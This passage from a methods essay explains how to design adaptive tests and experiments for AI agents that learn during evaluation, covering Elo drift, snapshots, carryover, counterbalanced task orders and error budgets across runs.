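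The platform now changes item ratings only in pairs. If a pupil does better than expected on one item and worse than expected on the next, or the reverse, one item's rating goes up and the other's goes down by the same amount, so the average difficulty stays fixed. Only about 35% of answers lead to an update, which is acceptable with a million answers a day but would be a problem with a few hundred agent runs.

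The second problem comes from adaptive selection and occurs even if nobody learns. Bolsinova, Gergely and Brinkhuis (2025), in *Keeping Elo alive*, simulated 1,000 people of constant ability, who each answered 1,000 items from a bank of 200. When the computer chose items adaptively and updated the items' difficulties, strong people's ratings kept rising and weak people's kept falling. The effect was greatest with a large K and a target success rate of 50%, the rate standard adaptive tests aim for.

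The problem arises because the computer matches items to people using ratings that contain errors. A strong person tends to get items with high difficulty ratings, and some of those ratings are too high at that moment. The person succeeds more often than the ratings predict, so their own rating rises too far. The computer then selects items with even higher ratings, and the errors reinforce one another. The problem disappeared when Bolsinova and colleagues selected items by their true difficulty and the person's true ability. Since nobody knows these values in practice, the researchers propose keeping two parallel sets of ratings, so that the choice of items no longer depends on the current errors.

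Holding the difficulties fixed also solves both problems. In the simulations that did this, ratings settled under adaptive selection, with hardly any bias at a target of 50%. When testing agents, it is therefore safest to calibrate the tasks on agents that start each one afresh, then keep the difficulties fixed while a learning agent takes the test.

### Comparing one agent at two times

An evaluator may only want to know whether an agent has improved, for example after a month of use. *Adaptive measurement of change* gives the same test-taker an adaptive test on each of two or more occasions and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. A simple version divides the difference by its standard error:

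$$z = \frac{\hat\theta_2 - \hat\theta_1}{\sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}}$$

A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. With 45 well-targeted Rasch items on each occasion, both standard errors are about 0.30, so the ability estimate has to change by at least 0.83 logits. With 100 items on each occasion, a change of 0.55 logits is enough.

Adaptive tests are well suited to measuring changing ability because their difficulty follows the test-taker. Weiss and Von Minden (2011), in *Measuring Individual Growth With Conventional and Adaptive Tests*, simulated 200 people over five occasions, with either no growth or one of four growth patterns. Each adaptive test began at the person's last ability estimate. In the pattern with the fastest early growth, true ability averaged 2.48 on the last occasion. Adaptive tests with highly discriminating items gave an average estimate of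 2.50. Fixed tests aimed at the starting level gave 2.82 when the researchers converted the number of correct answers to an ability estimate, and 1.73 when they scored the same answers with item response theory.

These fixed tests were a weak comparison because all their items had difficulties near 0. A fixed test with a wider range of difficulties would have done better, but its designer would have to know in advance how much people would improve. *Adaptive measurement of individual change* (2008) likewise found that adaptive tests were better than conventional ones under all the conditions it examined, and needed far fewer items.

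The method still assumes that ability stays constant within each occasion. Suppose the agent learns 0.02 logits per item during two tests of 45 items and learns nothing in between. Each estimate is roughly the average ability during that test, so the second is about 0.9 logits higher than the first. The evaluator would find a significant improvement more than half the time and might credit it to the month of use between the tests, although the testing caused it. Testing copies of the agent saved on the two dates would prevent this.

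The method also assumes that items keep their difficulties. *Adaptive Measurement of Change in the Context of Item Parameter Drift* notes that all earlier research on the method had assumed this. An agent that saved its solutions from the first test would find the same tasks much easier the second time, and the method would report this as a gain in ability. Ordinary calibration errors matter less. Cooperman, Weiss and Wang (2022), in *Robustness of Adaptive Measurement of Change to Item Parameter Estimation Error*, found that the method can still measure change accurately if the bank is informative at the person's level. It did worse at very low and very high levels, where the bank was less informative.

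### Agents that jump, forget or learn from only some tasks

Most of these models come from education, where pupils learn gradually, but an agent's ability can change a lot after a single task. The agent may add to its notes the one instruction it needed for a whole group of tasks, or lose that instruction when the notes grow too long for the prompt.

Smooth models react slowly to such jumps. If an agent's ability suddenly rises by 2 logits, an Elo rating with K = 0.2 needs about 16 items to make up half the difference and about 31 to come within half a logit. The agent may have changed again by then. Vermeiren and colleagues' platform raises K when a pupil keeps scoring above or below expectation, which shortens the delay but makes the rating noisier while K is high.

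*Knowledge tracing*, another method in the review by Sigfrid and colleagues, treats learning as a jump. A student either has or hasn't mastered a topic, and one who hasn't has a fixed probability of mastering it after each item. Suppose the initial probability of mastery is 0.20, students who have mastered the topic still fail 10% of the time, those who haven't guess correctly 20% of the time, and the chance of learning after each item is 10%. One success raises the probability of mastery to 0.58, and a second raises it to 0.87. This model seems to better describe an agent that either has or lacks a key instruction. But the standard version assumes that students never forget and that all items on a topic are equally difficult, so it can't guide an adaptive test without changes.

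Evaluators can also search the results for the point where ability jumped. *Testing for a General Changepoint in Medical and Psychometric Studies* explains the *changepoint test*, which compares the hypothesis that nothing changed with the hypothesis that something changed after a certain item. Once evaluators find a changepoint, they can estimate ability separately before and after it. This works for one or two large jumps with many items between them, but not for an agent that makes a small jump after every third task.

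None of these models can show from a single run whether a rising success rate comes from steady practice, one useful lesson or easier tasks. To separate the possible effects, evaluators need data in which they vary independently:

| Possible effect | Data that would identify it |
|---|---|
| Every task adds a little ability | The same tasks early in some runs and late in others |
| Only successes teach | Many runs from one starting state, with later results compared after a success and after a failure |
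| Only related tasks teach | Runs in which a task follows a related one, and runs in which it follows an unrelated one |
| The agent forgets | Related tasks at several distances from each other |
| One lesson causes a jump | Several tasks of known difficulty just before and just after the lesson |

Some of these comparisons are much easier with software than with people. Early mathematical models of learning, which Verhelst and Glas show to be special cases of their own model, assumed that every animal in an experiment started with the same ability. Psychologists knew this was unrealistic but assumed it for convenience. The assumption is true for copies of one snapshot, so if success on the first task predicts success on the second across many copies, differences in starting ability can't be the reason. The likely causes are carryover and, as with the pupils' day effects, some outside influence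 on the whole run, such as a slow server.

The number of runs this takes depends on the size of the effect. Suppose the agent succeeds on the first of two tasks half the time, and has a 50% chance of succeeding on the second after failing the first. If a success on the first task makes the second 0.5 logits easier, evaluators need about 260 runs before the effect is twice its standard error. If it makes the second task 2 logits easier, they need about 27. The large jumps that smooth models follow badly therefore take the fewest runs to detect. Evaluators who run each condition only three times, as Ye and colleagues did, would have to pool results from many pairs of tasks to detect an effect of either size.

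## How should a test of a learning agent be designed?

Evaluators should decide what they want to estimate before they choose a design, because the ranking of two agents that learn at different rates can change during a run. This *target quantity* could be ability at first contact, ability after a set amount of experience, the rate of learning, or average performance in use.

### Two learning curves that cross

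Suppose agent A starts with an ability of 1 and gains 0.01 logits per episode, while agent B starts at 0 and gains 0.03. Their abilities are equal after 50 episodes. If every task has a difficulty of 1, the agents compare as follows:

| Target quantity | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability at first contact | 1.0 | 0.0 | A |
| Ability after 60 episodes | 1.6 | 1.8 | B |
| Gain per episode | 0.01 | 0.03 | B |
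| Average success rate over the first 60 tasks | 57% | 47% | A |
| Average success rate over the first 200 tasks | 72% | 78% | B |

A company that needs 60 tasks done should choose A, even though B is better by the end, but a company that needs 200 done should choose B. If users will wipe the agent's memory after every task, only the first row matters.

In *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems*, Baker, New and colleagues (2023) list the time an agent needs to reach a threshold as another possible measure. The choice of threshold can also reverse the ranking. A reaches an ability of 1.2 after 20 episodes and B after 40, but B reaches 2 after 67 episodes and A after 100. Baker and colleagues evaluated five learning systems for an American defence research programme and found early on that no single measure was enough.

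Rankings of real agents also depend on what the test measures. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on sequences of related problems, such as 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. For each agent, it reported the reward relative to a fixed baseline and the gain over the same agent without memory. Of two agents that kept a notepad, the one with GPT-5.4 had the higher reward (8.0% compared with 3.5%), but the one with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the higher gain (18.2% compared with 7.8%). The difference in reward is within the margin of error, but the difference in gain is clear.

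Asawa and colleagues calculate this gain by dividing an agent's improvement by the most it could have improved, so it isn't a rate of learning. On a scale up to 1, an improvement of 0.2 is a gain of 25% for an agent that starts at 0.2 and 50% for one that starts at 0.6.

Evaluators could pick whichever of the many available measures favours their agent. The FDA, the American drug regulator, advises researchers to define the main outcome of a clinical trial in advance, and treats later changes as almost always unacceptable. Evaluators of learning agents should also define their main measure in advance, including the number of episodes after which they will take it.

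### Matching the design to the target

| Design | What it estimates | Main assumptions | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive items given to copies of one snapshot | Ability at the moment of saving | The copies are complete and isolated, and the listed difficulties hold for this agent | How fast the agent learns, and how other runs would have turned out |
| A fixed learning phase, then adaptive probes on fresh copies | Ability after a set amount of experience | As above, and the learning tasks resemble those in use | How able the agent would be after different experience |
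| Counterbalanced task orders | Average performance, and how it changes over a run | Position affects all tasks about equally, and carryover is short or similar between tasks | Ability at any one moment |
| Anchor items spread through a run | Change during the run | The anchors get easier only if the agent improves | Whether the agent improved at the skill or got used to the format |
| Paired runs with memory on and off | What memory adds | Turning memory off changes nothing else | How quickly the agent learned, and from which tasks |

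The first two designs need snapshots, which evaluators can't always take. When they can, a snapshot taken before the first episode is enough to estimate ability at first contact. Estimating ability after experience also requires a learning phase.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) is a recent example of learning followed by probing. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, agents learned from 150 tasks. The researchers then froze the agents' memory and tested them on 60 other tasks. On WebShop, a simulated shop, the agents learned from 200 tasks and were tested on 100. The ScienceWorld test used new versions of the same 30 task types, so it shows how well learning carries over within familiar types, not to new ones.

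These tests used fixed sets, but adaptive probes would also work if each one went to a fresh copy of the agent.

Repeating the probes at several points gives a learning curve. Baker and colleagues alternated learning with evaluation in this way, and *L2Explorer* (2022), a simulated world for testing learning agents, lets evaluators periodically freeze the agent and test it separately. When several agents learn together, pausing one can affect the result. In *Sharing Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Knowledge via Modulating Masks* (2023), agents shared what they learned, so the researchers evaluated a separate agent while the others continued.

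An agent's opportunities to learn during a test should not depend on its success, unless they will also depend on it in use. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 professional tasks with five levels each, and agents must pass each level to unlock the next. The best system passed 47.7% of the levels. But an agent that would fail only the first level of a task scores zero on it, while one that would fail only the last scores 80%. The first agent also misses the experience that the later levels would have provided. The benchmark allows evaluators to start at any level, which would avoid this problem. All the systems did the tasks in the same order, so the results can't show how much the order mattered.

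### Why a pause doesn't remove what an agent has learned

Medical researchers have long dealt with carryover in *crossover trials*, in which each patient receives two treatments one after the other. Half the patients get them in one order and half in the reverse. Higgins, Eldridge and Li (2024), in *Including variants on randomized trials*, explain that each patient serves as their own control, so the trial needs fewer patients. Using both orders equally also cancels *period effects*, which are changes over time that the treatments didn't cause.

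Carryover is harder to deal with. Suppose an agent succeeds on 50% of tasks without memory and 60% with it. In half of the runs, memory starts off and the evaluator later turns it on, so the success rate rises by the full 10 points. In the other half, memory starts on and the evaluator later turns it off. If the agent keeps using what it learned, perhaps because its notes are still in a code repository, it scores 60% in both periods. The average difference across all runs is then only 5 points.

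Medical researchers usually add a *washout*, a period without treatment that lets the first drug leave the body. This works for treatments with temporary effects on stable conditions, such as asthma or epilepsy. Higgins and colleagues say that vaccines don't suit a crossover trial because their effects can be permanent.

The effect of learning often lasts, like a vaccine's, instead of wearing off like an asthma drug's. If an agent saves what it learned to a file, a week's pause won't remove it. Giving the agent unrelated tasks in between doesn't reliably remove it either. In *SEA-Eval*, one agent kept much of its reduction in token use after three such tasks. Deleting the file removes what was learned if there are no other copies, but this is a reset rather than a washout.

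Statistical corrections for carryover are a poor substitute for a design that avoids it. *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials* discusses one correction for trials with a single patient, which is to ignore the first results after each switch. This requires an untestable assumption about how long carryover lasts, and it cannot work if the learning is permanent. Another option is to test for carryover and use only the first period if the test finds any. Higgins and colleagues call this method discredited, because differences between the groups at the start can also affect the test. *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* recommends designing the trial to avoid carryover where possible, which is simpler than modelling it.

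An evaluator should test an agent in separate runs with memory on and off. If only one run is possible, the evaluator can do the memory-off episodes first, since they should leave nothing in memory. But if a website changes between the memory-off and memory-on episodes, the effect of that change will look like an effect of memory.

### When the agent can't be copied

If evaluators can restart an agent but can't copy it partway through a run, they can vary the order of the tasks between runs. With four blocks of tasks, four runs are enough for a well-balanced design:

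| Run | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each block appears once in every position, so differences in difficulty between blocks cancel out when the evaluator compares positions. Each block also comes directly after every other block once, which balances carryover from one block to the next but not carryover that lasts longer. An adaptive test would break this balance because it chooses the order based on the results.

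Anchor items are tasks of known difficulty that the evaluator places at set points in the run, regardless of the agent's results. They should be different tasks of equal difficulty, because an agent could remember a repeated one. Anchors can show only large changes within one run. With 20 well-targeted Rasch anchors near the start and 20 near the end, the difference in ability has a standard error of 0.63 logits, so the agent would have to improve by more than 1.2 logits for the difference to be significant.

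Truong and colleagues suggest including items without feedback, so that the agent can't learn from feedback while the evaluator measures its ability. But the agent could still learn from the task itself, for example where to find a menu on a website. They also suggest varying session lengths and the gaps between sessions, to separate learning during a session from changes between sessions.

Xue and colleagues compared paired runs with and without memory in *PAST-Bench*. They also included episodes with irrelevant or outdated information, and counted a gain as evidence of learning only if it was larger than these controls could explain. Both runs in a pair need the same tasks, so the evaluator can't adapt the tasks to each run separately.

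### More runs or more tasks?

A long run in which the agent keeps its memory between tasks provides less evidence than the same number of independent tasks would, because one early lesson can affect many later results. The run is therefore the unit of replication for estimating the average score across runs.

Suppose the agent's expected success rate differs between runs with a standard deviation σ of 3 points, or 0.03. Each run has n independently drawn tasks, with a success rate p of about 50%. With R runs, the standard error of the average score is

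$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{R}\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\right)}$$

One run of 180 tasks has a standard error of 4.8 points. Using 360 episodes instead reduces it to 4.0 points if they form a single run of 360 tasks, or to 3.4 points if they are split into two runs of 180. The standard error of a single run never falls below 3 points, however many tasks the evaluator adds.

Higgins and colleagues describe the same problem in trials that assign whole classrooms to a treatment. If researchers analyse the children as if they had been assigned individually, the results look too precise. In one of their examples, the correlation between children in the same class is only 0.02, but 295 children provide as much information as 187 independent ones. For the agent, the correlation between results in the same run is 0.0036, yet 180 tasks provide as much information as about 109 independent ones.

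A standard deviation of 3 points between runs is plausible. In Ye and colleagues' study, the agent without memory had mixed results over three runs on 18% of the 180 GitLab tasks. Chance on those tasks alone would give a standard deviation of about 1.8 points between runs. With ReasoningBank, the observed standard deviation was 3.3 points, which leaves very roughly 3 points for differences in what the agent learned. Three runs give only an imprecise estimate, but it suggests that the effect isn't negligible.

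The calculation assumes new tasks in each run. If the second run repeats the same 180 tasks, the error from choosing those particular tasks doesn't shrink. With tasks as consistent as the GitLab ones, repeating them would give a standard error of about 4.1 points instead of 3.4. Repeating tasks is still fine if the evaluator only wants to know how the agent does on that set.

Ye and colleagues recommend reporting several runs and random task orders. A run through all 812 WebArena tasks cost them about $25 with GPT-5-mini, so repeating a test isn't always expensive.

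### A budget of 200 episodes with snapshots

Suppose the target is an agent's average ability after 20 episodes of experience, and that this ability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 logits. Each run needs 20 learning episodes, and the rest of the budget can go to well-targeted Rasch probes. With m probes in each of R runs, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.3^2 + 4/m}{R}}$$

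| Runs | Learning episodes per run | Probes per run | Standard error | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 180 | 0.33 | Unknown |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | 0.26 | ±3.4 |
| 4 | 20 | 30 | 0.24 | ±0.75 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 0.24 | ±0.67 |
| 8 | 20 | 5 | 0.33 | ±0.79 |

The intervals are wide because the evaluator has to estimate the variation between runs from the runs themselves, and two runs give almost no idea of it. Five runs are the best choice here. The full protocol would be:

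1. Write down the target, the scoring rule and the agent's version before testing.
2. Divide the tasks into a learning set, which should resemble the agent's real work, and a bank of calibrated probes. Keep closely related tasks out of the bank, unless the target includes remembering them.
3. Start five runs from the same snapshot. Give each one 20 tasks from the learning set, chosen and ordered at random.
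4. Save the agent at the end of each run, and give each probe to a new copy.
5. Choose 16 of the 20 probes adaptively, picking at random from the five most informative at the current estimate. Mix in four chosen at random from the whole bank, to check whether the listed difficulties fit this agent.
6. Stop after 20 probes per run.
7. Estimate ability separately for each run. Report the five estimates, their mean and a 95% interval based on their spread, along with the success rate during learning.

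A precision threshold would be a poor stopping rule here, because the standard error from one run's probes ignores the differences between runs.

To measure improvement as well, the evaluator could replace one of the five runs with 40 probes on copies of the starting snapshot. The difference between starting and later ability would have a standard error of about 0.42 logits, so the test could reliably detect only gains well above 0.8 logits. A budget of 200 episodes is enough to estimate one target quantity reasonably well, but not several.

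### The same budget without snapshots

If the evaluator can restart the agent but can't copy it after it has learned, every probe becomes part of the agent's experience. The test is then better aimed at measuring average success over a run and how the success rate changes from the first quarter of the run to the last.

The evaluator can choose 48 tasks that represent the agent's work, divide them into four blocks of 12 with similar difficulties, and use the four orders in the table above. Tasks within each block should come in a new random order in every run. This takes 192 episodes and leaves eight spare. The evaluator can use the spares to replace episodes that fail for technical reasons, if it is possible to restore the agent's state from before the failure. Otherwise, it is better to leave them unused.

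Results do not affect the choice of tasks, and every run continues to the end because stopping early would upset the balance. The report should give each run's overall score and, for each quarter of the run, the success rate averaged over the four runs.

Across the four runs, every quarter contains the same 48 tasks. If the tasks are as consistent as the GitLab ones, the difference between the first and last quarters has a standard error of about 5 points, compared with about 10 if every quarter had different random tasks. But the overall average depends heavily on those 48 tasks, so it is a less reliable guide to how the agent would do on other tasks.

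If the target is ability at first contact, the evaluator needs only to restart the agent, not to save snapshots of it. The agent can start afresh for each of the 200 items, and the test can be fully adaptive. If the evaluator can't restart the agent, there is only one run. The evaluator can then use anchor items and a growth model to describe how the agent changed during that run, but not how another run would have turned out.

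### When to stop adapting

Adaptive probes help less when runs differ, because better-chosen probes reduce only part of the error. Suppose the evaluator in the five-run protocol replaced the adaptive probes with a fixed set whose difficulties have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The standard error would rise from 0.24 to 0.26 for an agent of ability 0, and to 0.32 for an agent of ability 2. Adaptive probes are worthwhile when the agent's ability could be far from the middle of the bank, but a fixed set is almost as good when evaluators already know the agent's approximate ability.

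A fixed set of tasks in random order is better than an adaptive test whenever the agent carries its test experience forward, because an adaptive test would change what each agent learns. A fixed set is also better when the evaluator wants to compare an agent with its memory on and off, wants to estimate success on a particular mix of real tasks, or has too few earlier results to trust the difficulty estimates.
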